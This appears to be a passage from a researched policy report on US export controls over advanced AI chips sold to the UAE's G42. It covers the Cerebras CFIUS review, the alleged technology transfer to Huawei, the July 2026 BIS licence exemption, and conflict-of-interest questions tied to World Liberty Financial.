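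By November 2025 Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that it was storing their weights there. In its account that month, Microsoft did not mention the vault or explain how it protected the weights.

The known terms offer the least protection against the spread of technical knowledge. Microsoft says the agreement covers "technology transfer", but has not said whether this limits what engineers may do after they leave. The partnership was partly meant to spread technical skills. Microsoft opened an engineering centre in Abu Dhabi and by late 2025 employed nearly 100 engineers in the UAE.

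### The Cerebras review

American concern about G42 also delayed the US share listing of Cerebras, a California chipmaker that had built a supercomputer with G42. Cerebras applied to go public in September 2024. G42 had supplied 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares by April 2025, according to GovCon Wire's *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*. Because the purchase would give G42 a stake of more than 5 percent, it led to a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led government panel that examines foreign investments for national security risks.

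Cerebras and G42 had voluntarily notified CFIUS when G42 was planning to buy voting shares. They then changed the deal to non-voting shares, argued that these did not require a review and asked to withdraw their notice. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reported that CFIUS was still considering the matter in March 2025. News reports connected the review to G42's past Chinese ties. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025) attributed further delay to unfilled posts in the new Trump administration.

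On 31 March 2025 Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The switch to non-voting shares meant the purchase would give G42 no vote on company decisions. It did not reduce Cerebras's dependence on G42 as a customer, which probably gave G42 more influence than a small shareholding would. It also did not affect G42's use of Cerebras machines in California and Texas, where G42 trained its own AI models without having to import chips.

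Senate Banking Democrats listed the clearance first among ten Trump administration decisions that benefited the UAE. The decisions came after Emirati-linked investors put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration. In their account of the clearance, the senators offer no evidence that this money influenced CFIUS, and Cerebras had expected approval while Biden was still president.

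In October 2025, after the clearance, Cerebras withdrew its application to go public, and it filed a new one in April 2026, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). Its shares began trading in May 2026 and rose by almost 70 percent on the first day, according to Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026).

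## From chip caps to licence-free access, January 2025 to December 2026

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the administration left office, and limited how many advanced AI chips countries such as the UAE could import. Senate Banking Democrats describe three tiers: some countries could buy unlimited chips, "countries of concern" could buy none, and a middle tier, including the UAE, had a cap.

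The cap had no practical effect. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS had not formally repealed the rule as of July 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The older controls remained in force, so every sale of advanced chips to the UAE still needed a licence.

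President Trump visited Abu Dhabi that week, and the two governments announced a framework for selling the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. American companies running data centres there would get 400,000 and G42 would get 100,000, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* (2025). The plan included a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) estimates that the campus would have room for 2.5 million processors.

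The framework left the licence requirement in place. In October 2025 news outlets reported that the United States had approved billions of dollars' worth of chips for the UAE, but Bloomberg found that the first licence included none for G42. The Wall Street Journal had reported that some US officials wanted to end direct sales to the company.

### The missile-technology report

On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had transferred technology to Huawei. According to the newspaper, China then used the technology to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. This charge is more serious than anything in Gallagher's letter, because it describes an actual transfer with a military use.

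The newspaper had more sources for the general claim than for the details. Six people familiar with the intelligence told it that G42 technology had helped improve the missiles, according to India.com's summary, *THIS Muslim Country supplied India's biggest enemy technology* (2025). Two people said the technology had gone to Huawei. According to Middle East Eye's summary, two sources identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17, and two said the technology included software to optimise their flight. It is unclear from the summaries whether the same two people made each of these claims. All the sources were anonymous, and none of the underlying intelligence is public.

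Nobody has publicly identified the rest of what G42 allegedly supplied. US officials believed it would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan. They disagreed about whether G42 knew that its technology might help China's military, and the Financial Times could not determine who was right. G42 rejected the claims as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

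Accounts also differ on where the technology came from. Senate Banking Democrats wrote that intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology". They cited only the Financial Times article, which has "UAE technology" in its headline, and the other summaries do not describe the technology as American. Its origin matters because US export controls might not have applied to software that G42 had developed itself. Middle East Eye noted that the UAE may not have broken any laws. G42 is alleged to have transferred dual-use technology, but the available evidence does not prove that it leaked American technology.

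The intelligence also predates G42's agreement to leave China, so it cannot show whether the company kept to it. The intelligence probably helps explain why US officials were so insistent in 2023. The Week reports that Raimondo warned senior Emirati officials that it was "one strike and you're out". If the allegation is true, the checks on chips that the US government and Microsoft later introduced would not have prevented the transfer, since software can leave a company without any hardware moving.

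### The November 2025 approval and G42's monitoring

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called the transfer unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025). He still urged the administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Three weeks later, on 19 November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

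That was about a third of G42's yearly share under the May framework, and enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. The department had reportedly withheld approval until the UAE followed through on promises to invest in the United States. The approval therefore depended partly on investment as well as on confidence in G42's security.

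Ambassador Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. G42 had received only that batch, of undisclosed size, when BIS stopped requiring a licence in July. American officials therefore had very little experience of G42 running its own advanced chips under a licence.

G42 had meanwhile offered to let the US government monitor its data centres. On 23 February 2026 it announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" as part of Pax Silica, a State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain. Jacob Helberg, the department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that month that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". This system would let American officials check whether anyone was using G42's computing clusters in breach of US export rules. Helberg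 called it "unprecedented", according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

Live monitoring could help to police remote access, but it was unclear how much of the system existed. After a meeting with Emirati officials on 26 March, the State Department described G42's "Regulated Technology Environment" as operational. The department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Senate Banking Democrats objected that G42 owned the assurance framework and could write standards to suit its own chip purchases.

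### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for G42's chips, at least for nine months. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the rule published in the Federal Register, moves the UAE out of two groups subject to extra controls on chemical, biological and missile technology and into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies. Countries in that group can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences.

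The rule does not free the whole country from chip licensing. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Emirati state-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify just because of their government links, but any company in the UAE can apply to join the list. MGX, a technology investment company that Tahnoon controls, must still obtain licences, though BIS intends to review applications involving it favourably. For the most powerful chips, the remaining licence requirement is based on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had promised to rescind.

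Eastland and King pointed out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the rule sets no limit on how many chips an exempt company can buy. G42 could therefore legally exceed the 100,000 a year that the 2025 framework allotted it. G42's exemption covers only advanced computing items, whereas the UAE government and the eight American companies can also receive other controlled goods, such as some military and space equipment.

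G42's and Core42's exemptions expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The commerce secretary would decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as 10 April, but the date in the rule is 6 April. BIS did not define a "U.S. company", so it is unclear whether incorporating in America would be enough or Americans would have to own most of the shares.

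### Who counts as an end user

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list. An exporter who knows that G42 will pass chips to an unapproved company cannot use the exemption to ship them to G42. The condition covers the resale or loan of chips, but enforcing it depends on exporters and BIS finding out about later transfers.

The condition is less clear about customers who rent computing power. BIS took its definition of "end user" from existing regulations and did not explain whether it includes someone using the chips over a network. G42 and Core42 sell computing services, so a broad reading would require approval for almost every outside customer and make the exemption nearly useless to both companies. BIS probably regards the company operating the chips as the end user.

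BIS stated that being on the list does not override its controls on prohibited users and uses. Chinese-owned companies in Abu Dhabi still need a licence to receive the chips. Exporters may also need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese company. According to Covington, this requirement applies if the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It also covers Americans who knowingly support such training.

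These controls still allow considerable remote access. A Chinese company could rent chips to train an ordinary commercial model or run an existing one without clearly triggering them. A military customer could hide its purpose, and an exporter may know nothing about customers who sign up after delivery. Il Foglio goes slightly too far in reporting that the regulations do not stop foreign clients from renting Emirati computing power, because the military restrictions remain. But the main limits on Chinese remote access came from conditions in export licences, as Just Security explains, and G42 no longer needs a licence for new purchases.

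G42 might still refuse Chinese customers under its own monitoring system, or to stay in Washington's favour, but the rule does not make the exemption conditional on that system. The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement reportedly banned Chinese companies from training models, but that ban concerned Microsoft's technology, and there is no public evidence that it covers chips G42 buys for itself.

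### Alliance and diversion

BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's value as an ally, citing the country's support during Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that an American export control officer was stationed there. TNW relays a Wall Street Journal report that Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. BIS did not discuss G42's history with Huawei in explaining the rule.

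Supporters of cooperation have long argued that refusing American technology would push Abu Dhabi towards Beijing. The Jerusalem Post reported that the CIA officer sent to assess G42 in 2023 became a channel through which Emirati officials learned what changes Washington wanted, and that his work helped to ease American suspicions. Helberg told the February hearing that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate", according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

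The Huawei argument is a good reason to sell G42 chips but a weaker one for dropping the licences. Microsoft, and later G42, had obtained American chips under licence, and G42 had not gone back to Huawei. Licensing was slow, which frustrated Emirati leaders, but it let American officials set conditions and withhold the next shipment if G42 broke them.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip export controls in the Biden White House, warned that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China". Eastland and King identify diversion and remote access as the main security concerns. McGuire also argued that sales to the UAE would worsen the chip shortage in the United States and slow American AI development. This concern would apply even if every chip stayed in Abu Dhabi and G42 turned away every Chinese customer.

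Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, raised the UAE's status in an August letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She wrote that the UAE was the only member of Country Group A:5 that belonged to no international export control regime, and that it had long been a transit point for illegal shipments to China and the Middle East. Citing Politico, she added that the administration had overruled career staff who warned that China might obtain the technology.

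Without licences, the government must rely more on inspections and investigations after the chips arrive. BIS may not have enough people for this, as its chief said enforcement was understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). Just Security adds that model weights may become harder to protect from theft, since the government now has less legal authority over the sites and less information about them.

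None of these critics has produced evidence that American chips reached China through G42. They argue that there is a risk of this happening, and the small number of chips delivered before July is weak evidence for either side.

### World Liberty Financial

Critics also suspect that the president's family business influenced the policy. The half-billion-dollar Emirati investment made just before the inauguration gave a company associated with Tahnoon 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, is a co-founder of World Liberty. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Xiao and Edelman, G42's chief executive and general counsel, joined World Liberty's board.

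The deal stayed secret until The Wall Street Journal revealed it in January 2026. In the meantime, MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the Commerce Department had approved G42's chips. On the day the July rule took effect, Warren said that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the sale of the stake (Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026)).

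Helberg rejected the accusation of favouritism in February. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE could not otherwise have obtained the technology, when the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. In a letter published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, House Democrats asked Lutnick whether he had ever discussed export policy on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. They noted that Kessler had testified that he took no part in such conversations, but had not said whether Lutnick had.

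G42's chairman had business ties to the president's family while the president's officials decided what G42 could buy, which was a clear conflict of interest. It is unproven whether this changed their decisions. The administration favoured chip exports generally, and the UAE's support in the Iran war could also explain the July rule. But Helberg's answer predates that rule and does not explain why officials dropped the licence requirement instead of only approving chips.

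### Congress and the ownership talks

Members of Congress have mostly responded by asking for information. House Oversight Democrats asked for a review of whether Tahnoon's stake had influenced the chip licences. On 23 July Warren invoked the export control law to demand BIS documents about loopholes created by the attempt to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In August she asked Lutnick for any analysis of whether Chinese military or intelligence agencies might get access to G42's chips. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove planned to open an investigation once Democrats regained the House majority, Capitol Releases reported.

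New laws could tighten the rules for the UAE whatever BIS decides about G42. When the July rule came out, Congress was considering several bills to restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The White House and the chip industry opposed the bills.

Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned, and in July The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were considering a new corporate vehicle in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. By early December 2026 neither a sale nor an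 extension of the April deadline appears to have become public.

TNW argues that American ownership is the only arrangement that G42 would not have to renew. The eight American companies' exemptions have no expiry date, but G42 could also ask BIS to keep it on the list as an Emirati company. An American majority owner would give the US government more legal authority over G42 and could replace its managers. A holding company registered in the United States but still under Tahnoon's control would change much less. BIS will have to decide whether that is enough. It has reason to look closely at who controls the buyer, because 42XFund moved to Lunate, another of Tahnoon's companies. Even with American owners, the data centres would remain in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law.
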